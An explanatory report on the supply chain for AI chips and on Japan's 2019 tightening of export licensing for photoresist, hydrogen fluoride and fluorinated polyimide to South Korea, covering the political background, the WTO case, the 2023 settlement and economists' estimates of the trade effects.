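# Allied chip suppliers and joint control of AI compute: lessons from the 2019 Japan–South Korea materials dispute

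## How are AI chips made, and which parts can governments control?

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in training or running an AI model. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, and the processing power the chips provide is called AI compute. Making an AI chip takes machines, chemicals and memory from a handful of firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Some of these firms have one or two serious rivals, and some have none.

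Governments want to control AI compute because the most capable models need a lot of it, so a state that cannot buy enough chips will find it harder to build such models for its army or industry. Some people also see chips as a way to enforce safety rules on whoever trains the most powerful systems, since hardware is easier to count and locate than software.

Most limits of this kind target China, but in July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials (photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide) to South Korea, a fellow US ally. Much of the alarm that followed came from where these materials are used in chipmaking.

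### From a design to a working processor

Nvidia, the American firm that sells the most AI chips, owns no chip factories. Its engineers design the chips with specialised software. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) puts the American share of that software at 85%. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips in the United States, as do Huawei and Cambricon in China. These six companies seldom disclose how many chips of each type they sell, so the research group Epoch AI estimates their sales.

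Nvidia sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms, usually TSMC of Taiwan. Counterpoint Research estimated that TSMC had 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for SMIC of China. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5% in the previous quarter. IDC (2026) expected a share of 44% for the year, using a wider definition of the market that includes firms that manufacture their own chips. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including display drivers, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI processors, which need its newest production lines.

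The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds the circuits on it layer by layer. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey 2019), a US International Trade Commission staff paper, describes a process of over 300 steps and more than 50 types of machine, in a factory that costs $10 billion or more. Many of the steps repeat for each layer, as the factory lays down a film, prints a pattern on it, etches the pattern in, cleans the wafer and inspects it.

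Applied Materials, an American firm, is the leading maker of machines that deposit films. Around 2018 it had slightly more than half the market for machines that do chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react to form a solid layer.

Printing begins with photoresist, a liquid that changes chemically where light strikes it. A machine called a coater/developer spreads it over the wafer and, after the exposure, washes away the unwanted parts. Tokyo Electron of Japan held 91% of the market for these machines in 2025, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), which Tokyo Electron requested. The photoresist comes largely from Japanese companies such as Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical. South Korea bought 88% of its imported photoresist from Japan in 2018, though the Japanese firms' share of the world market may differ. Makioka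 and Zhang also compare prices, reporting that the Japanese product cost South Korean buyers about $150 a kilogram and the Chinese product about $5. The two were almost certainly different goods, and a factory could not simply swap one for the other.

The wafer then goes into a lithography machine, which shines light through a patterned mask onto the photoresist. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The more advanced versions of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China’s Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025) explains that in EUV machines made by the Dutch firm ASML, a laser hits droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, and mirrors in a vacuum steer the resulting light to the wafer. An EUV machine costs $100 million to $300 million. Only ASML makes EUV machines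 fit for mass production. In 2024 it had about 94% of the whole lithography market, and Japan's Canon and Nikon shared the rest.

A factory without EUV can still make chips of the generation that the industry labels 7 nanometres by exposing a layer several times with DUV machines. Past that point, costs rise and more chips are faulty. The older DUV machines therefore matter to governments too. ASML's monopoly also depends on companies outside the Netherlands, since ASML makes only about 15% of the parts. The German firm Zeiss supplies the optics, and Cymer, an American subsidiary of ASML, supplies the light source.

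Etching cuts the printed pattern into the film below. Around 2018, the US company Lam Research had roughly 60% of the market for etching machines, ahead of Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials. Tokyo Electron's share of dry etching, which uses reactive gases instead of liquids, was 23% in 2025.

Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride, alone or dissolved in water, to strip layers off the wafer and clean it, and chemical firms also turn it into gases for dry etching. China mines more than half of the world's high-grade fluorspar, the ore it is made from, and also leads in crude hydrogen fluoride. But Goodman and colleagues found the Chinese product too impure for advanced chips, because traces of other elements can spoil a circuit. Japanese firms buy and refine it, and Japanese press reports in 2019 put their share of the hydrogen fluoride that chipmakers use for etching at 70%. A new supplier has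 to match that purity and then wait while each customer spends time and money testing its product.

Between steps, inspection machines look for faults. KLA, again American, had about 55% of that market around 2018.

Fluorinated polyimide plays little part in making AI chips. It is a strong, heat-resistant film that can replace glass in flexible screens, so a shortage would hurt phone makers long before it hurt anyone building AI data centres.

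AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of ordinary memory chips joined by dense wiring, because a processor sits idle when it cannot fetch data fast enough. Memory makers run their own factories, which use the same cycle of steps and also need photoresist and hydrogen fluoride. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix of South Korea at 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron of the United States at 18%. Samsung may have since overtaken SK Hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate from the brokerage Bernstein that Samsung's HBM sales were $8.7 billion in the third quarter, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. The estimate is rough because Bernstein inferred it from regional export statistics. Both firms are South Korean, which matters more for export controls than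 which of them leads.

In the final step, packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a shared base, a technique with the trade name CoWoS. IDC reports that TSMC has raised its target for this work to 125,000 wafers a month, but Counterpoint Research found that demand for advanced packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the finished chips go to a few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned a combined 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

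| Step or input | Main suppliers and shares | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia (US), then others; few firms disclose unit sales | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Contract manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) 75%, Samsung (South Korea) 6%, SMIC (China) 5% | Q3 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) 94%; all EUV machines for mass production | 2024 | TrendForce |
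| Coater/developers | Tokyo Electron (Japan) 91% | 2025 | Envalith |
| Dry etching machines | Tokyo Electron 23% | 2025 | Envalith |
| All etching machines | Lam (US) about 60% | about 2018 | Goodman and colleagues |
| Chemical vapour deposition machines | Applied Materials (US) just over 50% | about 2018 | Goodman and colleagues |
| Inspection machines | KLA (US) about 55% | about 2018 | Goodman and colleagues |
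| Photoresist | Japanese firms, 88% of South Korea's imports | 2018 | Makioka and Zhang |
| Hydrogen fluoride for etching | Japanese firms, about 70% | 2019 | Goodman and colleagues |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron (US) 18% | Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |

The market shares for Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are out of date, and the market has shifted a little since. *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025* (Castellano, 2026) reports that Lam, KLA and ASML gained share that year in the markets they serve, while Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron lost some. The leading companies are the same. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* lists ASML, Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron and KLA as the five largest toolmakers, with ASML taking $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion market.

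### How an export control works

To control exports, a government lists goods and technologies that have both military and civilian uses, and exporters then need a licence to send anything on the list abroad. Japan and the United States both list hydrogen fluoride because it can be used to make weapons of mass destruction. They also list photoresist and fluorinated polyimide.

The exporter applies to the government (the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry in Japan, usually the Department of Commerce in the United States) and names the end user, the firm that will use the goods rather than a trader who might pass them on. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. They can also single out particular end users, as the United States does with its Entity List of foreign companies to which Americans may not supply goods or services without a licence. The United States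 added Huawei to the list in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020.

The burden on exporters depends largely on the kind of licence. A bulk licence covers many shipments over several years, so the exporter can ship as orders arrive. An individual licence covers a single contract, and the exporter must report details such as the end user, the product's specifications and the technology each time. Japan also keeps a "white list" of countries whose buyers get simpler licensing for a wide range of goods.

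A government can therefore tighten a control by moving a customer from bulk to individual licences, as Japan did with South Korea in 2019 for the three materials. It doesn't have to add anything to its control list or ban any sales. Each contract then needs an official's approval, and the buyer cannot know in advance how long that will take. This uncertainty alone hurts a factory that runs day and night, even if every licence is eventually granted.

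### Chips, memory, machines and materials

Governments have four things to withhold, and they work at different speeds.

Blocking exports of finished chips is the most direct control. It limits the buyer's compute from the next shipment, but it doesn't affect the buyer's own factories, which can keep learning to make substitutes. The United States has the most power to block these exports because most of the leading designers are based there, although the chips are made mainly in Taiwan.

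Memory is a separate target because a country that can make processors may still lack the high-bandwidth memory they need. South Korea has authority over most of that memory. According to Counterpoint Research, the Chinese memory maker CXMT increased its share of the general memory market from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. But in the firm's figures for high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for the whole market.

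Controls on machines act more slowly but have deeper effects. A factory that cannot buy new lithography or etching machines will struggle to expand or to move to finer circuits, but its existing machines keep running as long as someone maintains them. Servicing therefore matters nearly as much as sales, and a government that blocks it can affect equipment its firms sold years ago. Tokyo Electron earned about a quarter of its revenue in the year to March 2026 (626 billion of 2,443.5 billion yen) from its field business, which sells parts and refits for installed machines. TrendForce also describes Chinese attempts to take DUV machines apart and copy them, which damaged the machines and ended with a call to ASML for help.

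Chipmaking materials are a smaller market than chipmaking machines, with worldwide sales of $73.2 billion in 2025 compared with $135.1 billion for machines, according to the industry association SEMI (2026). But a factory uses materials up and has to keep buying them, so a cut-off hurts as soon as stocks run out. The damage can far exceed the value of the materials. South Korea bought about $398 million of photoresist from Japan in 2018, and the industry that relied on it brought in a fifth of the country's exports.

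Chipmakers had already faced a materials shortage in 2014, when the conflict in Ukraine raised the price of neon by 600%. A few firms in Ukraine supplied most of the purified neon gas used in lithography. Goodman and colleagues report that chipmakers had little choice but to pay and recycle what gas they could, since new capacity would take years to build. That shortage was not aimed at chipmakers, whereas Japan chose which three materials to restrict and which customer to target.

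No government can withhold all of these supplies alone. The United States has most of the chip designers and three of the five largest toolmakers, but EUV machines come from the Netherlands, coater/developers and the best photoresist from Japan, most high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, and the processors from Taiwan. If two countries make the same product and only one stops selling it, buyers can turn to the other. Each government also has exporters with good reasons to keep selling (Tokyo Electron took 34% of its revenue from China in the year to March 2026), and some of the governments have old disputes with each other. These differences could make joint control hard to sustain.

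## What did Japan do to South Korea in 2019, and why?

In July 2019 Japan moved its exports of the three chipmaking materials to South Korea from bulk to individual licences, and in August it took South Korea off its white list. Neither step banned any sales. Japanese officials said they were worried about South Korea's control of sensitive goods, while South Korea's government called the measures retaliation for court rulings on forced labour during the Second World War. Shinzo Abe, Japan's prime minister at the time, later gave an explanation much closer to South Korea's.

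### The court rulings of 2018

Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and during World War II Japanese companies put conscripted Koreans to work in factories, mines and shipyards. When the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1965, Japan gave South Korea $300 million in grants and $200 million in loans, and both governments declared the claims between them settled.

On 30 October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Nippon Steel to pay four wartime workers 100 million won (about $88,000) each. The judges held that the 1965 agreement did not cover damages for forced labour under an unlawful occupation. A month later they also ruled against Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. The sums were small for such large companies, but other victims had similar claims, and in January 2019 a South Korean court approved the seizure of some of Nippon Steel's shares in a local joint venture.

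Japan insisted that the 1965 agreement had settled the matter and that the rulings broke international law. South Korean President Moon Jae-in's government replied that it could not overrule its own courts. Military relations also worsened in December 2018, when Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of locking its targeting radar onto a Japanese patrol plane. In June 2019 South Korea proposed a compensation fund financed by companies in both countries, but Japan rejected it and pressed for arbitration. The Heritage Foundation (2019), an American think tank, reported that a senior Japanese Foreign Ministry official had already warned of "responsive measures" if South Korea refused to cooperate.

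### From bulk to individual licences

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced the new rules on 1 July 2019 in a one-page notice, *大韓民国向け輸出管理の運用の見直しについて* (2019). Officials wrote that trust between the two countries had suffered badly and that improper cases had come up in export controls involving South Korea, but they did not describe the cases. From 4 July, exporters would need individual licences for the three materials and the technology for making them. METI also opened a public consultation on removing South Korea from the white list.

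Newspapers in both countries soon described the change as something close to an embargo. The Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a Japanese body that advises exporters, tried to correct them in *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019). CISTEC explained that an individual licence can last as long as the contract it covers, whereas Goodman and colleagues wrote that exporters would need a licence for each shipment. The exporter submits the contract and a certificate promising that the goods will not be put to military use or passed on without consent. The 90 days that many reports mentioned was the standard processing time under Japanese administrative law, and CISTEC expected most reviews to take less.

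The rules also covered only some grades of these materials. For photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, only advanced grades are on Japan's control list, such as the photoresists for EUV lithography, so a South Korean factory could keep buying older grades without a licence. But most of the hydrogen fluoride that chipmakers use is pure enough to be on the list.

CISTEC shared the Japanese government's view that the new rules were purely a security matter, but chipmakers were more worried. Industry sources told Goodman and colleagues that licences might take three months or more, long enough to stop production. METI announced the first approval on 8 August, five weeks after the rules took effect, and more followed that month. Even then, South Korean buyers disliked depending on a licensing process whose speed might vary with relations between the two governments.

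### The white list and South Korea's response

The consultation ran from 1 to 24 July and drew 40,666 responses, about 95% of which supported removing South Korea from the list. According to Goodman and colleagues, opponents' reasons included harm to Japanese industry. Anyone could respond, and people with strong views were the most likely to, so the figure does not reliably measure Japanese public opinion. It does suggest that Abe's government faced little political risk at home in taking a hard line on South Korea.

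Abe's cabinet approved the removal on 2 August, and it took effect on 28 August. South Korea had been the only Asian country on the list. No country had been removed before, according to an AFP report carried by the Bangladeshi news agency BSS (2019).

Legally, the removal had less effect than the July change. Only the simplest type of Japanese bulk licence is reserved for exports to white-list countries, so exporters with strict internal checks could keep using the other types for most listed goods. But South Korea lost its exemption from "catch-all" controls, which require a licence even for unlisted goods (except food and timber) if the exporter knows that they may end up in weapons or if METI tells it to apply.

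South Korea responded by removing Japan from its own list of trusted partners. Its trade minister, Sung Yun-mo, announced the change on 12 August, and it took effect in September. That month South Korea also complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

The response that most alarmed the United States came on 22 August, when South Korea announced that it would end the General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA), a 2016 pact that lets Japan and South Korea share military intelligence directly, mainly about North Korea's missiles. Hours before the pact was due to lapse in late November, South Korea suspended its decision and paused its WTO complaint, and Japan agreed to resume talks on export controls.

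Senior officials held those talks on 16 December. Four days later METI eased the rule for photoresist, allowing a bulk licence for exporters with a continuing relationship with the same customer. It still required individual licences for hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide, and South Korea stayed off the white list.

### The United States and its two allies

The United States has military alliances and troops in both countries. Its diplomats urged the two governments to talk, and the State Department offered in a statement to help arrange a dialogue (The Korea Post, *U.S. prods S. Korea, Japan to seek 'creative' solutions to trade row*). But David Stilwell, the department's senior official for East Asia, said in July that the United States would not mediate. President Donald Trump said getting involved with Japan and South Korea would be "like a full-time job". Japan removed South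 Korea from its white list despite American appeals.

The United States pushed much harder over GSOMIA. Its defence secretary, Mark Esper, went to Seoul in November and publicly urged South Korea to keep the pact. This difference fits a wider pattern. In *Walking a Fine Line*, Wiegand and Lee (2025) examined 478 dealings between Japan and South Korea from 2012 to 2023 and found that the United States intervened in only 21, most often over North Korea. The three countries also kept meeting about North Korea throughout the dispute, 58 times between 2018 and 2022. Wiegand and Lee conclude that the United States steps in when a quarrel threatens its ability to deal with North Korea, and otherwise leaves its allies alone.

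They worked from published chronologies, so they would have missed any private pressure from American officials. Still, the former officials they interviewed gave a similar account. Stilwell compared the quarrel to a domestic dispute in which the peacemaker fares worst. In 2019, at least, the United States did not treat the supply of chipmaking materials between two allies as a security interest equal to missile intelligence.

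### The case at the WTO

South Korea revived its WTO complaint in June 2020. Its trade ministry said Japan had shown no willingness to settle after months of talks (The Japan Times, 2020). Japan blocked the first request for a panel of judges on 29 June, arguing that South Korea had gone back on an agreement to resolve the matter through dialogue. A second request succeeds automatically, so the WTO set up the panel on 29 July.

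South Korea argued that the licensing rules caused needless delay, cost and uncertainty, and that Japan had imposed them for political reasons. WTO rules generally forbid members from restricting exports or treating one member worse than another. Japan relied on the national security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which allows a member to take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations. These include war or another emergency in international relations, and trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment.

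The United States has long read the words "it considers" to mean that the exception leaves everything to the government concerned, which would give a panel nothing to decide. But in 2019, a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that it could check whether the conditions were met. A second panel agreed in June 2020, in a case that Qatar had brought against Saudi Arabia, and it accepted some of the Saudi measures and rejected others.

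Both of those cases were decided under the clause about emergencies. Japan and South Korea were hardly in such an emergency, so Japan would probably have needed the clause about military supplies. Trade lawyer Jingyuan Zhou noted in *New WTO Ruling on National Security in Qatar-Saudi Arabia Case* (American Society of International Law) that no panel had ever ruled on that clause. A panel would have had to decide how broadly it applies. Photoresist that Samsung uses to make phone chips does not supply an army, but Japan argued that such goods could be diverted to one. If the possibility of diversion is enough, the exception covers almost any advanced material or chip.

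Japan's past arguments might have weakened its defense. As a third party in earlier cases, it had argued that a government using the security exception must name its security interest and explain why the action is necessary. By that standard, Japan would have had to say much more about the improper cases.

The panel's members had not yet taken their seats when South Korea suspended the complaint in March 2023, so the panel never heard the case. A ruling might have settled little, because the loser could have appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had stopped taking cases after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Raja (2020), in *Panels set to examine Indian duties on ICT goods*, reports that at the meeting that set up the panel, the United States again rejected a proposal from 121 members to fill the vacancies. The United States also reserved the right to take part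 in the case as a third party.

### The settlement of 2023

Yoon Suk Yeol, who became South Korea's president in 2022, wanted better relations with Japan. On 6 March 2023 his government announced that a fund paid for by South Korean companies would compensate victims of forced labour, so that the Japanese companies would not have to pay. It halted the WTO case the same day, but a trade official quoted in Inquirer's *S.Korea to halt WTO dispute process while discussing Japan's export curbs* called this "a pause" that South Korea could end if the talks went badly.

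The talks took three days. On 16 March, as Yoon met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo, METI announced that it would bring back bulk licences for the three materials. Officials explained in *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) that South Korea had improved its export control authority and regulations and would withdraw its WTO complaint. South Korea restored GSOMIA in full within a week. On 23 March the new licensing rules took effect and South Korea withdrew the complaint.

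The two governments still disagreed about what had happened. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented the deal as the end of the restrictions in *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023). Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters that his ministry had never used the word "lift" and had only revised how it ran the controls (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura*, 2023). He wanted to see more progress before putting South Korea back on the white list. Japan's cabinet restored South Korea to the list on 27 June, effective 21 July, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023).

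### Security or retaliation?

Japan's security case had some substance. Hydrogen fluoride can be used to make chemical weapons. Japanese media reported in July 2019 that South Korea had recorded 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods since 2015, including hydrofluoric acid sent to the United Arab Emirates and ingredients for the nerve agent VX. Japan also complained that South Korea had avoided talks on export controls for three years. JIIA (2021), a paper from a Japanese think tank, also attributes the measures to weaknesses in South Korea's export controls. METI found in 2023 that those controls had improved, which implies that they had shortcomings before.

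But South Korean authorities had caught those 156 cases themselves, which could equally mean that their controls worked. They also inspected companies that imported the chemicals from Japan and reported no sign of shipments to North Korea. METI has never publicly identified the improper cases. Worry about chemical weapons might explain a check on hydrogen fluoride, but EUV photoresist has little use without an EUV machine, and hardly any factories had one in 2019.

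The timing also suggests that Japan was responding to the court rulings. It acted eight months after the first ruling and within weeks of rejecting South Korea's proposed fund, and it restored bulk licensing ten days after Yoon's government took over the compensation. METI cited South Korea's withdrawal of its WTO complaint as one reason for easing the rules, although the complaint had no bearing on whether chemicals were leaking out of South Korea.

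The most direct evidence of retaliation comes from Abe. In interviews after leaving office, he said the restrictions were a response to a South Korean government that had offered no solution after the rulings. He also said Japan had linked the two issues to make South Korea take the forced labour problem more seriously, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Publication of Former Japanese Prime Minister Abe's Memoir*. Abe may have wanted to look tough in hindsight, but his account is hard to dismiss because he was conceding what South Korea had tried to prove at the WTO. METI officials may well have had genuine concerns about South Korean controls, but retaliation better explains Japan's timing and choice of materials.

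### Relations since 2023

In August 2023 Yoon, Kishida and President Joe Biden agreed at Camp David to try out an early-warning system for supply disruptions. Japan and South Korea had also started a consultation on economic security that spring.

All three leaders have since left office. Lee Jae-myung, who became South Korea's president in June 2025, had attacked Yoon's compensation plan in opposition, but in office he said he would respect the existing agreements with Japan. In January 2026 he visited Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi in her home region of Nara. The 2023 licensing terms appear to have survived the changes of government, but a later Japanese government could reverse them. The cabinet can amend the white list again, and METI can withdraw bulk licences by a notice like the one of March 2023, which took effect the day it was issued.

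## What happened to trade in the three materials?

Japan put hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide under the same licensing rule on the same day, but the effects on trade differed widely. Exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea collapsed in July 2019 and were still far below their earlier level two years later. Photoresist sales jumped, dipped and recovered within a year, while fluorinated polyimide sales fell slightly. The rule covered most of the hydrogen fluoride that chipmakers buy but only a very small share of the other two materials. Officials also took longest to approve hydrogen fluoride exports.

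### How economists measured the effect

Customs totals alone cannot show the rule's effect. Demand for memory chips fell in 2019 and the pandemic followed within months, so South Korea might have bought less from Japan anyway. Makioka and Zhang therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in trade the rule affected with the change in trade it did not affect. Both were affiliated with RIETI, a research institute attached to METI. They released a first version of their paper in 2023 and published a revised version in an economics journal in 2024.

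The first version uses the value of Japanese exports by product and destination for each month from January 2017 to May 2021, almost three million observations in all. In simplified form, the equation is:

log(exports) = β₁ × (South Korea × hydrogen fluoride × after) + β₂ × (South Korea × other two materials × after) + fixed effects + error

Each bracket equals one when all its conditions hold and zero otherwise, and "after" means from July 2019. One set of fixed effects removes whatever affected all Japanese exports to a country in a given month, such as a lockdown. Another removes whatever affected a product everywhere in a given month, such as a worldwide fall in demand for hydrogen fluoride. The last removes lasting patterns, such as South Korea's consistently large purchases of hydrogen fluoride from Japan. β₁ measures the change specific to hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea after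 the rule.

The estimate of β₁ was −2.111. Because the equation is in logarithms, this means that the value of exports fell 87.9%, to e^−2.111 (about 12%) of what it would otherwise have been. The quantity fell 97.5%. Exports of the other two materials did not fall.

### Hydrogen fluoride

The gap between the two hydrogen fluoride figures means that the average price of Japan's remaining shipments rose almost fivefold relative to the comparison trade. In 2018 South Korea paid about $1.77 a kilogram for Japanese hydrogen fluoride, which suggests that most of it was ordinary bulk liquid. The remaining shipments were probably small amounts of more expensive grades, such as etching gas.

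The quantity was 99.9% lower in the second half of 2019 than in 2017, relative to the comparison trade, and still about 95% lower in 2020 and early 2021.

These results assume that, without the rule, hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea would have followed the same trend as the comparison trade, which nobody can test directly. The trends already differed somewhat before the rule. In the first half of 2019, the quantity exported was about 60% lower than in 2017, relative to the comparison trade, though the value was slightly higher. Makioka and Zhang calculated that the fall in value would remain statistically significant even if departures from the shared trend after July 2019 were nine times as large as the largest one before.

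The policy may also have affected the exports used for comparison. If Japanese firms sold their spare hydrogen fluoride to customers in other countries, the rule raised exports to those countries, and the gap with South Korea overstates the loss. Makioka and Zhang repeated the estimate without the United States, China, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, and the main result held.

The usual measures of statistical uncertainty are also unreliable here, because the rule covered only three products going to one country. For the revised version, Makioka and Zhang reran the equation 1,000 times, each time pretending that the rule had covered some other product or destination. The real fall in hydrogen fluoride, 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019, stood out clearly from these placebo results. They then built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other trade flows that had tracked South Korea's imports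 of Japanese hydrogen fluoride before the dispute. Chinese hydrogen fluoride and Japanese inorganic oxygen compounds made up three quarters of the mix. Actual imports fell below this mix when the rule took effect.

South Korean data show much the same collapse. In *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, Kim (2024) used monthly Korea Customs Service data for 2018 to 2020. Imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell by 82% in July 2019 and averaged 88% below their earlier level over the following 18 months.

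Some of the lost trade may have gone elsewhere. Makioka and Zhang estimate that, after the rule, Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States rose by 94.6% and South Korea's imports from the United States rose by 281.5%. They suggest that Japanese firms found new American customers or sent the chemical to South Korea through the United States.

Any such detour must have been small. South Korea bought only $0.6 million of hydrogen fluoride from the United States in 2018, against $73 million from Japan, so even a fourfold increase would have replaced very little of the Japanese supply. Much of the increase was also a rebound, since imports from the United States had fallen to about 7% of their 2017 level, relative to the comparison trade, in the first half of 2019.

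Makioka and Zhang saw no drop in Japan's output of hydrofluoric acid, chips or chipmaking machines in charts of METI's monthly production survey, but they did not test this formally. In the revised version of their paper, they tested Japan's total exports of hydrogen fluoride and found no statistically significant fall.

In 2022 Hayakawa, Ito and colleagues published a broader study, *The Impact of the U.S.-China Conflict and the Strengthening of Export Controls*, which used monthly Japanese exports from January 2017 to December 2021 and found no significant effect from controls that Japan had introduced or tightened. The two findings are compatible, since the average effect across many controlled goods can be insignificant even if exports of one of them collapse.

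### Photoresist and the Belgian route

South Korea's imports of Japanese photoresist rose by 92% in July 2019 as buyers stocked up. Two months later they had fallen by 66%. Kim does not state the baseline for that fall, but it must be the July peak, because imports for the second half of 2019 were almost exactly normal overall. The low point was therefore about two thirds of the usual level. Imports stayed there for six months while factories ran down their stocks, and were back to normal a year after the announcement. Over the full 18 months they averaged 10% more than before the dispute.

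This agrees with Makioka and Zhang's finding that exports of the other two materials did not fall. They estimate that exports of the two together rose by about 45%, but this estimate loses statistical significance under a much milder version of the test that the hydrogen fluoride estimate passed, so it is safer to read it as no change.

Makioka and Zhang put the restricted EUV grades at under 1% of the photoresist customs category by weight. Their share by value could have been far larger, since EUV photoresist costs roughly $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan averaged $150 a kilogram in 2018. At 1% of the weight, EUV grades would have made up about a quarter of the value. Their share was probably much smaller in 2019, when few factories used EUV machines, but the steady totals are still weak evidence of what happened to trade in the grades Japan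 restricted.

Samsung bought those grades from RMQC, a joint venture between JSR of Japan and the Belgian research centre IMEC, and its purchases were enough to last six to ten months. In the third quarter of 2019, the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium was about ten times what would be expected from the comparison trade. Almost all of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, because Belgium had previously sold South Korea photoresist at under $6 a kilogram and was now shipping much more expensive material.

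Makioka and Zhang call South Korea's shift to Belgian photoresist a successful substitution. Kim disagrees, because Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose along with Belgium's sales to South Korea, which suggests that Japanese material was reaching South Korea through Belgium. He therefore leaves Belgium out when he calculates Japan's share of the market.

Customs records cannot show how much of the work took place in Belgium. If RMQC made the photoresist there, Samsung avoided METI's licensing but still depended on a Japanese company. If the goods only passed through Belgium, the licensing still applied, at least on paper, because Japan's rules apply to the final destination. Either way, the diversification was limited. It protected Samsung from delays at METI but would have been little help if JSR had stopped selling.

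### Why the figures for dependence disagree

Published figures for South Korea's dependence on Japan before the dispute vary widely, especially for fluorinated polyimide. A share of about 94% circulated in 2019, but Kim's data give 45% and Makioka and Zhang's give 21%. Makioka and Zhang also state that Japanese firms supplied more than 90% of South Korea's imports of two of the three materials, but in their own table only photoresist comes close to that.

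The main reason is that customs services have no category for "fluorinated polyimide". They sort goods by numerical codes whose first six digits are the same worldwide, and each country then adds its own digits. Makioka and Zhang used six-digit codes, and Kim used South Korea's ten-digit codes.

| Material | Japan's share, Makioka and Zhang (2018) | Code | Japan's share, Kim (January 2018 to June 2019) | Code |
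|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 88% | 370790 | 94% | 3707901010 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | 281111 | 43% | 2811111000 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | 391190 | 45% | 3906909000 |

For photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, Kim's codes are subdivisions of Makioka and Zhang's, and the narrower category gives a higher Japanese share, as one would expect if Japan is strongest in the specialised grades. For fluorinated polyimide, the two studies measured different goods. In the international system, heading 3906 covers acrylic polymers, while 3911 covers a mix of resins that have no heading of their own. Neither code isolates the restricted material. The 94% figure probably comes from a narrower product category, which would make it a better guide to the specialised film but a poor one to polyimide in general.

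The studies' findings for the period after July 2019 also depend on which code they used. In Makioka and Zhang's data, South Korea's imports of Chinese hydrogen fluoride grew throughout the period, and its total imports of the chemical changed little relative to other goods. In Kim's narrower category, imports from China fell by about 35% and total imports fell by about 53%. Kim suggests that South Korean firms were buying more of the chemical at home.

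Even the ten-digit codes cover more than the controlled products. The polyimide in existing display panels needed no licence, according to CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019). When controls apply to such a small part of a category, total trade in the category can stay flat whatever happens to the restricted part. In Kim's figures for fluorinated polyimide, imports from Japan rose 9% in July 2019 and averaged 17% below normal over the next 18 months, but his category is so broad that the change may be unrelated to the dispute.

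### A collapse without a ban

Kim points out that Japan never formally banned any shipments, yet trade in hydrogen fluoride almost disappeared. He attributes this to South Korean buyers switching suppliers, because the new procedure made Japanese supplies more trouble to obtain and less certain, and the buyers already got more than half of their imported hydrogen fluoride elsewhere. He builds a formal model of this choice. Photoresist buyers had few alternatives, so they stockpiled instead.

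The timing does not fit this account well, because testing a new supplier's hydrogen fluoride takes far longer than the few weeks in which imports from Japan collapsed. A simpler explanation for July is that buyers could not get the chemical. Hydrogen fluoride exporters lost their bulk licences on 4 July, and nobody yet had an individual one. Most photoresist needed no licence, so importers were free to double their orders.

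According to CISTEC, by 1 November 2019 METI had approved three applications for EUV photoresist, after 30 to 40 days each, and two for hydrogen fluoride gas, after 50 to 90 days. Exporters of fluorinated polyimide did not apply until mid-September, because their customers did not need new supplies, and METI approved those applications in about 15 days. CISTEC lists no approval for liquid hydrogen fluoride but says one was a matter of time.

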